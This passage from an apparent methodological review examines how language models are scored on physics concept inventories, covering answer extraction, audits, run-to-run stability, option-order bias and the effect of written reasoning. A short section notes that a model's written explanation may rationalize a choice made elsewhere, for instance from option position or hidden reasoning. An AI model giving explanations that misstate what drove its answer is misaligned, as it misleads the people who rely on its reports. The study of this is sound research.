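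- a flexible rule that looked for a letter in parentheses
- a rule that asked the model for a labelled answer field and then searched for it
- a broader list of phrases, including "X is the correct answer"
- a rule that took the last capital letter standing on its own

The ranking of the models changed with the rule. The smallest of the three Qwen3 models came first under the strict rule and third under the broader list of phrases. The differences were even larger on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with the strict rule, 68.4% with the broader list and 72.1% with the extraction program built for that benchmark. A reader who saw only the 15.3% would think a capable model was barely better than guessing.

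Such patterns can easily misread answers to physics questions. In one response that Jo and colleagues print, the last-letter rule picked up a "C" that was a unit in the text of an option. Physicists write C for coulombs and A for amperes, and test items often label two objects A and B. "A" is also a common first word, so a rule that takes the first capital letter would score "A steeper slope means a higher velocity" as option A. Some of the patterns that Jo and colleagues used accept only the letters A to D, which is right for MMLU but would miss every E on the FCI or the TUG-K. When a question asks which statement is *not* correct, a search for "is correct" may find a statement that the model has ruled out.

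Taking the last answer in the response handles self-corrections sensibly, but it fails when the model answers first and explains afterwards. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked models for numerical ratings. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating at the start, and the program recorded a number from the explanation instead. This happened in only 25 of 2,400 trials, but in 14 of them the wrong number was still a possible rating, so a check for impossible values could not have caught it. Such a check would also miss a wrong letter from A to E, because every letter in that range is a possible answer.

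These errors are much more common when the model writes out its reasoning. Molfese and colleagues measured the agreement between pattern matching and human readers at 97.9 out of 100 when the prompt fixed the format, but only 84.3 with written reasoning. A researcher who uses the same pattern in both conditions will therefore score the responses with written reasoning less accurately.

A second language model can extract the letter from a response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first matches the response against a series of patterns, then sends it with the question to GPT-4o mini to extract the letter. If GPT-4o mini returns a letter, it overrides the pattern match. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, also combined patterns with GPT-4o mini. They checked the results by hand for two models, and the extracted letter matched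 a person's reading in 99.7% and 99.3% of cases. But all their prompts asked for an option letter, so the responses were easier to read than a chatbot's reply to a bare screenshot.

Methods for extracting the chosen letter from a written response can be inaccurate. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several on hand-labelled responses to opinion-survey questions. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small language model, was right 35% of the time with no examples, 72% with four, and 99% after being trained on 1,000 labelled responses. Today's models follow such instructions far better, but the spread is a good reason to check any method on one's own data.

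A strong reader poses a different risk because it may solve the item itself, as Molfese and colleagues observed in reader models. The scored letter then partly reflects the reader's ability, and the reader can assign a correct letter to a response that gave no answer.

The results of Jo and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their method, Answer Regeneration, a model receives the question and the earlier response, followed by the word "Answer:", and then gives a letter. On MMLU this raised the scores of the five models by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points compared with the best pattern for each. Jo and colleagues also hand-labelled 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, and the regenerated answers matched the human labels far more often. But the score of R1-Llama-8B depended on which model read its responses. It was 68.8% when the model read its own, 67.5% with a very small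 Gemma model as reader and 72.5% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen may have read the responses more accurately, or it may have added knowledge of its own. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test as its own reader. This keeps another model's knowledge out of the score, but the model can still produce a letter that differs from the one in its response.

For a concept inventory, the reader model needs only the response, the list of options so that it can match words to letters, and an instruction that it may return "no answer". Without the question or the graph, it has much less opportunity to solve the item itself.

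The last method ignores the written response and takes the option letter that the model rates most probable as the first token of its response. This was the most common way to score multiple-choice benchmarks when Wang and colleagues examined it. They told six models to reply with a single letter and compared the first-token choice with the answer in the text. On MMLU the two differed in 9.0% of cases for the most consistent model and 51.4% for the least consistent, Llama 2 7B, which scored 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token. Llama 2 7B often began with a word such as "Sure", or declined to answer, and in those cases the ranking of the letters had little to do with what it then wrote. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that text answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the wording and order of the question.

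First-token probabilities can't reflect a model's visible reasoning, because the first token comes before it. A researcher who uses them to score a written-reasoning condition is actually measuring a direct answer. First-token scoring does suit a direct-answer condition in which the software allows only option letters, because the first token is then the whole answer.

### Auditing the extraction

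Any study that uses a program or a reader model should compare a sample of the letters it assigns with human coding, and should report the error rate separately for written and direct responses. Suppose written reasoning raises a model's score by six points, but the program misses correct answers in 4% of the written responses and in none of the direct ones. The published gain will be two points. If the program made this mistake equally often in both conditions, both scores would be too low but the gain would be correct.

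1. Before collecting any data, write down what counts as a non-answer, how to treat answers in words, whether to repeat failed runs, and how to score the non-answers that remain. Use the same rules for every model and condition.

2. Keep every raw response, including the unusable ones, together with the extracted letter and the pattern or reader that produced it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* describes a re-check of roughly 190,000 stored responses, which was possible because the study had kept the text. It had not kept the responses that yielded no value, so nobody can find out whether a better program could have read them.

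3. Draw a random sample from each condition, and have two people record the letter for each response. They should not see the answer key or the program's letter. The audit in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which covered 1,200 responses, showed annotators the correct answer and asked whether the response matched it. That is quicker, but it can hide cases where the program took the wrong letter and the response was wrong anyway, and it may tempt an annotator to be generous.

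4. Work out the error rate for each condition, and separate the answers that the program missed from those where it recorded a different letter. The sample has to be large enough to mean something. If 100 responses contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 300 it could be about 1%.

5. Outside the random sample, read every response that the program marked as a non-answer and every one that contains more than one candidate answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) flags responses of the second kind automatically. These extra readings are good for finding faults, but they don't belong in the error rate, because they are the hardest cases.

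6. If the program needs a correction, apply it to all the responses in all conditions and test it on a fresh sample. Pagadala and colleagues kept their original scores and reported the corrected ones beside them, which lets readers see how much the repair changed.

The random sample in step 3 is necessary even if the program finds a letter in every response, because more than half of Grok's misread ratings were still possible values. The readings in step 5 matter most when written reasoning appears to lower a score. For this reason, *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports both accuracy and the share of responses that end in a single valid letter. If both fall, the model may have failed to state an answer it had already worked out.

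## Checking whether answers are stable and follow from the reasoning

Even a correctly extracted letter may be a fluke. The model might choose another one on the next run or after someone rearranges the options, and the reasoning above the letter may not support it. Researchers use the word "reliability" for three separate things here:

- run-to-run stability, or how often a model repeats its answer when it gets exactly the same input again
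- robustness, or how often it keeps its answer when someone reorders the options or rewords the question without changing which option is correct
- psychometric reliability, or how consistently a test measures the people in a particular population

### Test reliability belongs to a population

Brown and Singh (2021), in *Development and Validation of a conceptual survey instrument*, describe psychometric reliability as the consistency of a person's scores if they repeated the test immediately. That is impractical to measure, so developers usually estimate it from a single sitting. A common estimate is the Kuder-Richardson index:

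KR-20 = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the total scores)

Here *k* is the number of items and *p* is the share of people who answer a given item correctly. The index is high when people who do well on some items also do well on the others, because this spreads out the total scores. On Brown and Singh's 33-item thermodynamics test, the index was 0.61 for students in algebra-based courses, 0.77 in calculus-based courses and 0.87 for graduate students.

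KR-20 makes little sense for repeated runs of one model. If every item goes into a fresh conversation, the answers within a "completed test" are independent of each other. Apart from chance variation, the variance of the total scores then equals the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items, where *p* is the proportion of runs that answer an item correctly. KR-20 therefore comes out near zero even if the model almost always repeats its answers. The total scores also vary little. The middle half of Polverini and Gregorcic's 60 ChatGPT tests scored between 10 and 12 out of 26, compared with 7 to 17 for the students. A study should report how often the model's runs agree, and quote KR-20 only for the students.

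### How many runs are enough

Physics studies have cut the number of runs per item from 60 to 30 and then to 10. According to Tufino and colleagues, the first cut raised the largest uncertainties for single items by only about three percentage points. They explain that later studies used 10 runs because newer models tend to choose the same option for an item every time, whether it is right or wrong.

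The standard error of an item's score, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *n* is the number of runs. For an item that the model gets right half the time, that is 6.5 percentage points with 60 runs, 9.1 with 30 and 15.8 with 10. Cutting from 30 runs to 10 therefore increases the error much more than cutting from 60 to 30 on items that the model gets right about half the time. Such items still exist. Without hidden reasoning, GPT-5.2 was right in 60% of runs on one relativity item and 43% on another.

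Ten runs are enough to estimate a model's average score on a whole test. With 26 items, run-to-run variation gives that average a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. Ten runs are less suitable for finding rare failures, since an error that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of being missed in ten runs and a 21% chance of being missed in 30.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right. Kortemeyer and colleagues submitted each screenshot to GPT-4o three times. If wrong answers were spread at random over the four distractors of a five-option item, three wrong answers would all match in 6.25% of cases (1/4 × 1/4) and all differ in 37.5%. Among the items that GPT-4o got wrong every time, all three answers matched for 53% and all differed for only 8%. Some clustering was likely anyway, because some distractors are more plausible than others, and not every inventory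 has five options, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Item Q4 of the relativity inventory is an even clearer case. It shows a drone flying at right angles to a boat's course and asks about the drone's speed as seen from the boat. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 chose the option that the speeds can't be compared without numbers. About 85% of students got the item right.

### What a majority vote does to a score

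Some researchers run each item several times and score only the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. Suppose a model is right in 60% of runs and otherwise always picks the same distractor. A vote over five runs is correct if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs pushes items towards always right or always wrong. If the model answers an item correctly in 40% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs is correct 32% of the time. If it is right in 90% of runs, the vote is correct 99% of the time, and if it is right in 10%, the vote is correct less than 1% of the time.

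The vote's accuracy also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the model is right 40% of the time and its errors fall evenly on four distractors, two correct runs are often enough to win the vote. With ties broken at random, the vote is correct about 55% of the time instead of 32%. For a concept inventory, 32% is probably more realistic, because the errors in Kortemeyer and colleagues' data clustered strongly.

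Based on the item results that Tufino and colleagues published, a vote over all 30 runs would raise Gemini 3 Flash's score from 97% to 100%, although the model got one item wrong in 13 runs. GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning would rise from 73% to 76%. Gemini 3 Pro would fall from 89% to 86%, or rise to 90% if a tie on Q4 were counted as correct.

Majority voting may also make no difference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice test of reasoning and reading. Taking the majority answer from five responses had no meaningful effect. Six of the models already scored above 90% with a single response, so they had little room to improve.

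A student takes the test once, so the closest equivalent for a model is its average score across single runs. A voted score describes a different system that answers each question five times and submits the most common answer. It can be worth reporting as a separate result.

### Changing the order of the options

Zheng and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024). They traced much of it to a bias towards particular option letters, as Ok, Park and Lee recount in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026). A model biased towards A will sometimes choose A regardless of the text beside it.

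Ok and colleagues tested 41 models with downloadable weights on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the model's chosen option changes between rotations. A model that always answers "A" counts as flipping, because A holds a different option each time.

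Flips were much rarer in accurate models (the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95). Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. With *K* options and accuracy *A*, the flip rate therefore can't exceed *K*(1 − *A*), which is 15% for a model that scores 97% on a five-option test. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model rated two options almost equally likely.

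Ok and colleagues also measure which letters a model moves to when its answer changes. They prove that, over a full set of rotations, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals its flip rate multiplied by how strongly the answers that flip lean towards particular letters. A model that often changes its answer with little preference for any letter can therefore get the same bias score as one that rarely changes but nearly always moves towards A. A study needs to report the flip rate to distinguish the two.

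Their main results come from first-token probabilities, so they describe answers given without written reasoning. *GYROval* (2026), in a review of earlier work, concludes that chain-of-thought prompting does not eliminate option bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the estimated preference for a position grew in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction and became stronger. The models were choosing between economic options with no correct answer, so position may have mattered more than it would on a physics item.

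Results for stronger models seem mixed. Ku shuffled the answer options in the law school questions and found no meaningful effect on accuracy. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark with images, reports an average change of 0.33% after shuffling and no change in the models' ranking. But in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), reordering the options or moving the correct answer on GPQA-Diamond changed the scores of reasoning models, mostly by more than 5 percentage points.

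The studies' designs may explain part of this. Random shuffling puts the correct answer at different letters on different questions, so a preference for A helps on some and hurts on others, and the average score barely changes. *Evaluation is All You Need* put every correct answer at the same letter within a test version, so a preference for one letter shifts the score in the same direction throughout that version. The average can therefore stay stable after random shuffling even when many individual answers change.

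Researchers who compare direct answers with written reasoning should rotate the options in both conditions and count how often the model switches to a different answer. They also need repeated runs in the original order, because some answers will change between runs even when the order doesn't. An option such as "none of the above" has to stay last, and if the options are labelled graphs, the labels in the image have to move too.

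Students appear to be less affected by option order, though the evidence is coarser. Brown and Singh randomly gave 226 students one of four versions of their test that differed only in the order of the options, and found no detectable difference in scores (p = 0.994). This is comparable to a model's average score staying the same after shuffling, but it doesn't measure a flip rate, because each student saw only one version.

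Ene and Webb (2019), in *A tale of two test setups*, analysed 3,480 students' answers to the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment. One online version randomized the order of the options in nine questions, which had no significant effect on the scores of students who spent more than about 13.5 seconds per question. Faster students behaved more like a model with a letter preference. On one hard question with nine options, 71% of the fast responses in the lowest-scoring group were among the first four letters, compared with 52% of the slower ones.

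Question order did matter when the questions were linked. Among the lowest-scoring students before the course, 65% got the first of three linked questions right when it opened the test, but 50% did when it appeared at a random place. The two versions also differed in page layout and ran in different semesters, so the shuffling may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason to keep linked questions together for the model if the students saw them that way.

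### Changing the wording

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models the questions from six benchmarks in their original wording and in five paraphrases, keeping the options in the same order. On average, a model's answers differed between wordings for 15–30% of the questions.

In those tests the models replied with only the number of an option, and the researchers took the most probable one. In a side experiment, Lunardi and colleagues had the models generate five chains of thought for each wording and took a majority vote. Consistency fell by about 7%, while accuracy typically rose by less than 3%. Chance affected only the chain-of-thought answers, so this experiment can't separate its effect on consistency from that of reasoning.

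Chance alone can produce a drop like this. Suppose a model gets an item right in 80% of runs whatever the wording, and otherwise picks one particular distractor. A vote over five runs is then correct 94% of the time, and the chance that six such votes all agree is only about 70%, so the item would look sensitive to wording in about three tests out of ten. Repeating the same wording six times would give a proper baseline. Lunardi and colleagues also note that only some of their models handled chain-of-thought prompting reliably, so the 7% is weak evidence about current models.

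However, changing a single word can greatly change a model's score. The first English translation of relativity item Q1 called a reference frame "comoving" with a body, and GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning answered correctly in 1 of 30 runs. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", the score rose to 80%. Both Gemini models answered correctly every time with either word. The students had taken the test in Italian, so GPT-5.2's original score partly reflected how it interpreted a word introduced in translation.

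Errors can also persist across languages. In Kortemeyer and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got the English version of some items wrong in all three runs, and only 18% of its answers to translated versions of those items were correct, compared with 82% for items it got right in English all three times.

### Right letters with faulty reasoning

Polverini and Gregorcic coded 780 of ChatGPT's responses to the TUG-K for sound reasoning and for a correct reading of the graph. Only 48% of the correct answers had both.

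| Content of the response | Correct answers (327) | Wrong answers (453) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, graph read correctly | 157 (48%) | 20 (4%) |
| Sound reasoning, graph misread or not described | 98 (30%) | 269 (59%) |
| Faulty or missing reasoning, graph read correctly | 17 (5%) | 47 (10%) |
| Neither sound | 55 (17%) | 117 (26%) |

The coders marked reasoning as faulty for any error, even an incomplete statement such as "constant position implies constant velocity", which leaves out that the velocity is zero. ChatGPT therefore didn't necessarily guess the other 52%. Some mistakes also didn't affect the answer. On relativity item Q15, Gemini 3 Pro misdescribed the picture in 25 of 30 runs but answered correctly in all 30, because the misreading concerned one of the wrong options. Polverini and Gregorcic did find responses that were correct by luck, in which a mistake in the reasoning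 and a misread graph together led to the correct option.

Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, found almost the reverse when they ran GPT-4 on each FCI item 40 times. Only one correct answer among nearly 700 had faulty reasoning. The faulty step was that doubling the push on a box doubles its acceleration, which ignores friction, but the conclusion that the box keeps speeding up was correct. Wrong answers with sound reasoning appeared on 14 of the 30 items.

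When GPT-4 correctly said that a ball would continue in a straight line but then picked a curved path, Aldazharova and colleagues coded the reasoning as correct. Unlike Polverini and Gregorcic, they did not score the reading of the figure separately. They also asked for an answer and a short explanation, and many of the responses they quote begin with the answer letter, so GPT-4 may have written the reasoning to fit the answer it had already given.

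Ku graded the reasoning in more detail, checking it against the test maker's official explanation for each of the five options. Each option was worth two points, one for a correct judgment and one for the right reason. On average, the reasoning earned 89% of the ten available points when the final answer was correct and 47% when it was wrong. Concept inventories rarely come with an explanation for every option, so researchers would have to write these before using the method.

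Students also choose correct options for bad reasons, which Brown and Singh list among the drawbacks of multiple-choice tests. Answer sheets don't record those reasons, so there is no student figure to compare with the 48%. Deducting marks from the model for faulty reasoning would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than the students.

### When the letter contradicts the reasoning

A coordination error occurs when a model chooses a letter that does not follow from the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Tufino and colleagues coded these errors separately from whether the reasoning was correct. If a model misreads a diagram, reasons correctly from what it described and picks the matching option, its answer is wrong but is not a coordination error. All 30 of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on Q4 were of this kind.

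GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning made coordination errors only rarely. Item Q6 is about how a falling apple moves as seen from an accelerating train. In one run, GPT-5.2 explained why the apple moves in a straight line with constant acceleration, then stated that a projectile must follow a parabola and chose that option. Two of its seven errors on Q10 were also pure coordination errors.

Q17, about a pendulum in free fall, produced more answers that did not follow from the reasoning. In 12 of 30 runs, GPT-5.2 wrongly concluded that the pendulum moves in a straight line, then selected "parabolic motion" as the "closest description", which suggests that it found no option matching its conclusion. With hidden reasoning on, GPT-5.2 answered this item correctly every time.

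A coordination error can also produce a correct answer from faulty reasoning. In two runs on Q2, GPT-5.2 misdescribed the diagram, then described it correctly near the end and chose the right option, even though that option didn't fit its reasoning as a whole.

Two coders agreed on every coordination judgement in a trial set of 180 responses, and one of them then coded the rest. But that set covered only Q1, Q3, Q15, Q16 and Q20, and none of the errors just described came from those items. The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence that two people would recognize the same coordination errors.

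In a stricter check, a coder reads the reasoning and the options without seeing the model's final letter, and records which option follows from the reasoning, or that none does. A second person then compares this with the model's letter. The coder should work without the answer key, because a correct letter makes muddled reasoning look better. The check requires reasoning that comes before the letter, and the coder has to ignore any sentence that already names the choice.

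### Whether the explanation shows what drove the choice

A model's written reasoning can match its chosen answer and still leave out what led the model to that answer. Tufino and colleagues stress that they coded the text of the responses, not the process inside the model, so a "visual error" in their study means that the written description of the picture is wrong.

The text of a response helps predict whether its answer is right. In the TUG-K data, the odds of a wrong answer were about 6.5 times as high when the response misread the graph or didn't describe it, and about twice as high when the reasoning was faulty. But this is a correlation, and a model that was already likely to choose a wrong option might describe the graph in a way that fits that option.

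Experiments that change a question's wording can give stronger evidence. When Q1 used the word "comoving", GPT-5.2's responses often described the reference frame as matching the body's velocity only for an instant. When it used "attached", they more often correctly described the body as staying at fixed coordinates in its own frame. The answers changed along with the explanations, as expected if the explanations reflected how the model had interpreted the question.

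Reordering the options can show that a model's explanation omits something that affected its answer. Suppose a model answering a physics question chooses one option when it is listed as A and another when the order changes, and both explanations discuss only forces. The order affected the choice, but a reader could not tell that from either explanation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* suggests that the written reasoning in its own results may rationalize a preference for a position. Researchers who rotate the options should therefore keep the explanations as well as the chosen letters.

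Hidden reasoning makes it harder to tell whether an answer follows from the reasoning. Of the models in Ku's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give users only a summary of their reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking return the full text. If a model has already chosen an option in its hidden reasoning, the visible explanation may be written afterwards to justify that choice, even when it comes before the answer letter. A coder can still check whether the explanation and the letter agree. A paper that reports such coding should state whether the coders read the full reasoning, a summary or only the visible response.

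## How much written reasoning changes the score

Turning on hidden reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on the relativity inventory by about 12 percentage points, which doubled its lead over the students. Tufino and colleagues submitted each of the 21 items 30 times at each of three reasoning-effort settings. The 267 students, who took the test on paper after a relativity course, averaged 61.5%.

| GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning | Average score | Lead over students | Items right in every run | Items right in under half the runs |
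|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 73.3% | 11.8 points | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 84.9% | 23.4 points | 11 | 2 |
| High | 85.9% | 24.4 points | 11 | 2 |

Nearly all of the gain came when reasoning went from off to medium effort. The extra point at high effort is about as large as the average's standard error from run-to-run variation, so it may be due to chance.

This inventory is unusually good for the purpose because neither its items nor its answer key had appeared online when the researchers ran the models. The FCI, by contrast, has circulated for decades, so a model may have learned its answers in training. In that case, hidden reasoning would add little to the score, even if it helps a lot on unfamiliar items.

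The prompt asked for a written derivation in every run, so the 12.6-point difference between off and high reflects hidden reasoning added to visible reasoning. The study has no runs where the model gave only a letter, so it can't show how much the written derivation changed the score. Without the derivation, GPT-5.2 might have scored well below 73.3%, or above it if describing the diagrams in words caused errors.

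The temperature changed along with the reasoning setting, but this probably explains little of the gain. Tufino and colleagues saw the same kinds of error when they reran the Gemini models at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7, and a different temperature is unlikely to raise an item from 2 correct runs in 30 to 27. A new study could be designed to avoid both problems.

The baseline also depends on the wording of one item. The 73.3% average uses a revised Q1, which says "attached" instead of "comoving". With the original word, GPT-5.2 would have averaged about 69.7%, only 8 points ahead of the students. Changing that word therefore moved the average by more than a quarter as much as hidden reasoning did.

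### The items behind the average

The results behind the average vary widely from item to item. The table gives the share of correct runs for the six items on which GPT-5.2 did worst with hidden reasoning off.

| Item | Off | Medium | High | Main type of error with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q15 | 7% | 60% | 90% | Misread picture |
| Q21 | 43% | 97% | 93% | Faulty physics |
| Q17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | Faulty physics |
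| Q20 | 10% | 63% | 50% | Misread picture |
| Q16 | 3% | under 50% | under 50% | Misread picture |
| Q4 | 0% | near 0% | near 0% | Misread picture |

Q15, Q17, Q20 and Q21 accounted for about 10 of the 12.6 points, and Q15 alone accounted for 4. Without Q15, the gain on the other 20 items would be 9 points. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which items a test contains, so the 12.6-point gain is not a reliable estimate for another inventory.

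Q17, about a pendulum in free fall, is the clearest example of an error that hidden reasoning can fix. The pendulum's rigid rod keeps the bob moving in a circle at constant speed. With hidden reasoning off, GPT-5.2 described the scene correctly, but in its wrong answers it argued that nothing could sustain the centripetal acceleration. The description already included the rod, so further reasoning could expose the mistake. Only about 31% of students got this item right, and turning hidden reasoning on raised the model's lead over them from 29 points to 69.

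On Q4, about the speed of a drone as seen from a boat, more working leads back to the same wrong option. If *d* is the drone's speed, *b* the boat's speed and θ the angle between their courses, then

(speed seen from the boat)² = *d*² + *b*² − 2*db* cos θ

The drone flies at right angles to the boat's course, so cos θ is zero and the speed seen from the boat is always greater than *d*. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly along the boat's course. In that case the cos θ term is not zero, and whether the speed is greater or smaller than *d* depends on the numbers. GPT-5.2 answered that the numbers are needed, which is correct for the picture it described.

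As reasoning effort increased, the number of correct runs on Q20 rose from 3 in 30 to 19 and then fell to 15. Tufino and colleagues interpret such falls as overthinking, in which too much scrutiny makes the model discard a correct option, and they point to Q16 and Q21 as the clearest cases. The rise on Q20 is almost certainly real, but the fall could easily be chance, since two sets of 30 runs would differ by at least that much about three times in ten even if the extra effort had no effect. On Q21, the number of correct runs fell by only one.

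### Why a misread diagram often stays misread

If a model reads a diagram correctly in a fraction *v* of its runs and reasons correctly in a fraction *l* of those, it gets the item right in about *v* × *l* of its runs, ignoring lucky answers. If it always reads the diagram correctly, better reasoning can raise the score from 60% to 100%, as on Q17. If it reads the diagram correctly in only one run in ten, the same improvement raises the score from 6% to 10%.

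In 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic tested ChatGPT on the TUG-K's elevator item. In every run, ChatGPT correctly set out to find the distance from the area under the velocity graph, but it reached the correct option only 10% of the time because it misread the graph. For example, if it read the speed after three seconds as 5 m/s instead of 4, the right method would give 7.5 m instead of 6.

The researchers then replaced the picture of the graph with a few sentences describing how the velocity rises in a straight line from zero to 5 m/s at about 3.75 seconds, stays there until 8 seconds and then falls. ChatGPT worked out the acceleration (5 ÷ 3.75, or 4/3 m/s²), the speed after three seconds (4 m/s) and the area of the triangle (½ × 3 × 4 = 6 m). It chose the right option in all 60 runs. The description made the task slightly longer, since a student with the graph can read off the speed of 4 m/s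 at three seconds.

Polverini and Gregorcic rightly offer this only as an illustration. They tried one item, on which the reasoning was already sound, and a graph can be described in many ways, some of which might have produced different answers.

A description of the graph would not have helped ChatGPT with item 17 of the same test. The model described the graph correctly but still got the item right in only 5% of runs, because it contradicted itself about how constant acceleration looks on a velocity graph. The item was the easiest on the test for students, 70% of whom got it right. Hidden reasoning might correct this kind of error.

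The relativity results only partly fit the pattern of reasoning fixing errors in logic but not misread pictures. The coders attributed GPT-5.2's errors on Q15 and Q20 mainly to misread pictures, yet hidden reasoning raised its score from 7% to 90% on Q15 and from 10% to at least 50% on Q20. The coding may partly explain this. Q15 and Q16 show containers of water on a slope, and GPT-5.2's first description of the drawings was usually too vague to judge. The coders therefore inferred how it had read them from the physics that followed, so they could have counted a wrong belief about how the water should tilt as a visual error.

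The model may also have corrected its reading of the image. The image stays in its input while it reasons, so with a longer chain of thought it can return to the picture and revise its description. Tufino and colleagues coded GPT-5.2's errors only for the runs with hidden reasoning off, so both explanations remain possible. Their data support the narrower conclusion that hidden reasoning fixed almost all of the physics errors but fixed the picture-reading errors on only some items.

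Image-based inventories remained difficult for language models in mid-2025, even with trained reasoning. In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) tested a range of models, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, on 102 items from four inventories. Nearly all the items require reading a picture. Scores ran from about 21% to about 76%, but the models differed in much besides reasoning, so this range doesn't measure the effect of reasoning.

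### Professional exams in 2023

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's scores on exams made for people alongside the percentiles of human test-takers. These are still the best-known comparisons of this kind, and they depend on written reasoning.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's prompt for each multiple-choice section included examples from a similar exam, with high-quality explanations and answers. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each new question at a temperature of 0.3, and OpenAI took the answer letter from that explanation. On some exams, including the SAT mathematics section, OpenAI added a step in which the model chose the letter at a temperature of zero after writing its explanation. The company attributed this difference in method to mismatched code and believed it had little effect.

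For most exams, OpenAI refined the method on one version of the test and ran the final version once. It reran two mathematics contests after finding a bug that had limited the length of responses. OpenAI doesn't mention any direct-answer runs in its description of the method, so readers can't work out how much of GPT-4's standing among human test-takers came from the explanations.

Outside collaborators tested GPT-4 on the bar exam, which US lawyers take to qualify, as a separate project with their own prompts. Martinez (2024) repeated the multiple-choice part for *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The original prompts asked GPT-4 to rank its top three options as if it were taking the exam, either with or without a justification and legal citation. Over 50 trials, its scores were nearly the same, at 75.4% with the justification and 75.8% without.

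The test may not have measured the effect of written reasoning, even though the result looks like evidence that there was none. The prompt asked for a ranking along with a justification, but didn't ask for the justification first. If GPT-4 wrote the ranking first, the justification came too late to influence it.

In another experiment, Martinez compared two more extreme prompts. The minimal prompt contained only "Please answer the following question", the question and its options. The other described the bar exam setting, specified the answer format and included several sample questions with answers and explanations. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with the first and 79.5% with the second. Among first-time test takers, those scores fall at about the 64th and 87th percentiles.

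The paper's abstract describes this as an effect of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting over basic prompting, but the prompts also differed in context and format. The earlier prompts, which included context and format instructions but no sample questions, averaged 75.6%. About half of the 8.6-point gain therefore seems to have come from telling GPT-4 what kind of exam it was taking and how to lay out its answer. The rest came with the worked examples, which could have helped by showing the format as well as by prompting explanations. The minimal prompt also didn't prevent GPT-4 from explaining its reasoning before it answered.

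The same problem affects an early study that included medical exams. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reasoning prompts and a "direct" prompt on 198 multiple-choice questions, a third of them from medical licensing and entrance exams. It measured agreement with the answer key on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with the direct prompt and between 0.74 and 0.83 with the reasoning prompts. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, gained almost nothing from them. But the direct prompt was a default condition, since it contained only the question and its options and didn't tell the model to answer without reasoning. If GPT-4 sometimes reasoned in writing anyway, the comparison understates how much written reasoning raised its score.

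### Large gains on calculation, small ones elsewhere

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

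They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. These experiments are closer to a proper direct-answer comparison than most, because the researchers checked that the direct responses gave the answer early and adapted how they extracted answers to each model and dataset.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
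| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning (everyday language, several inferences) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The 27.6-point gain in the first row is less relevant to student tests than it looks, because it comes from tests on which a model can't just choose the most plausible option. Three of the four mathematical datasets ask for a number or expression instead of offering options. The fourth, the graduate-level science test GPQA, is multiple-choice, but all 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt, about what guessing would give.

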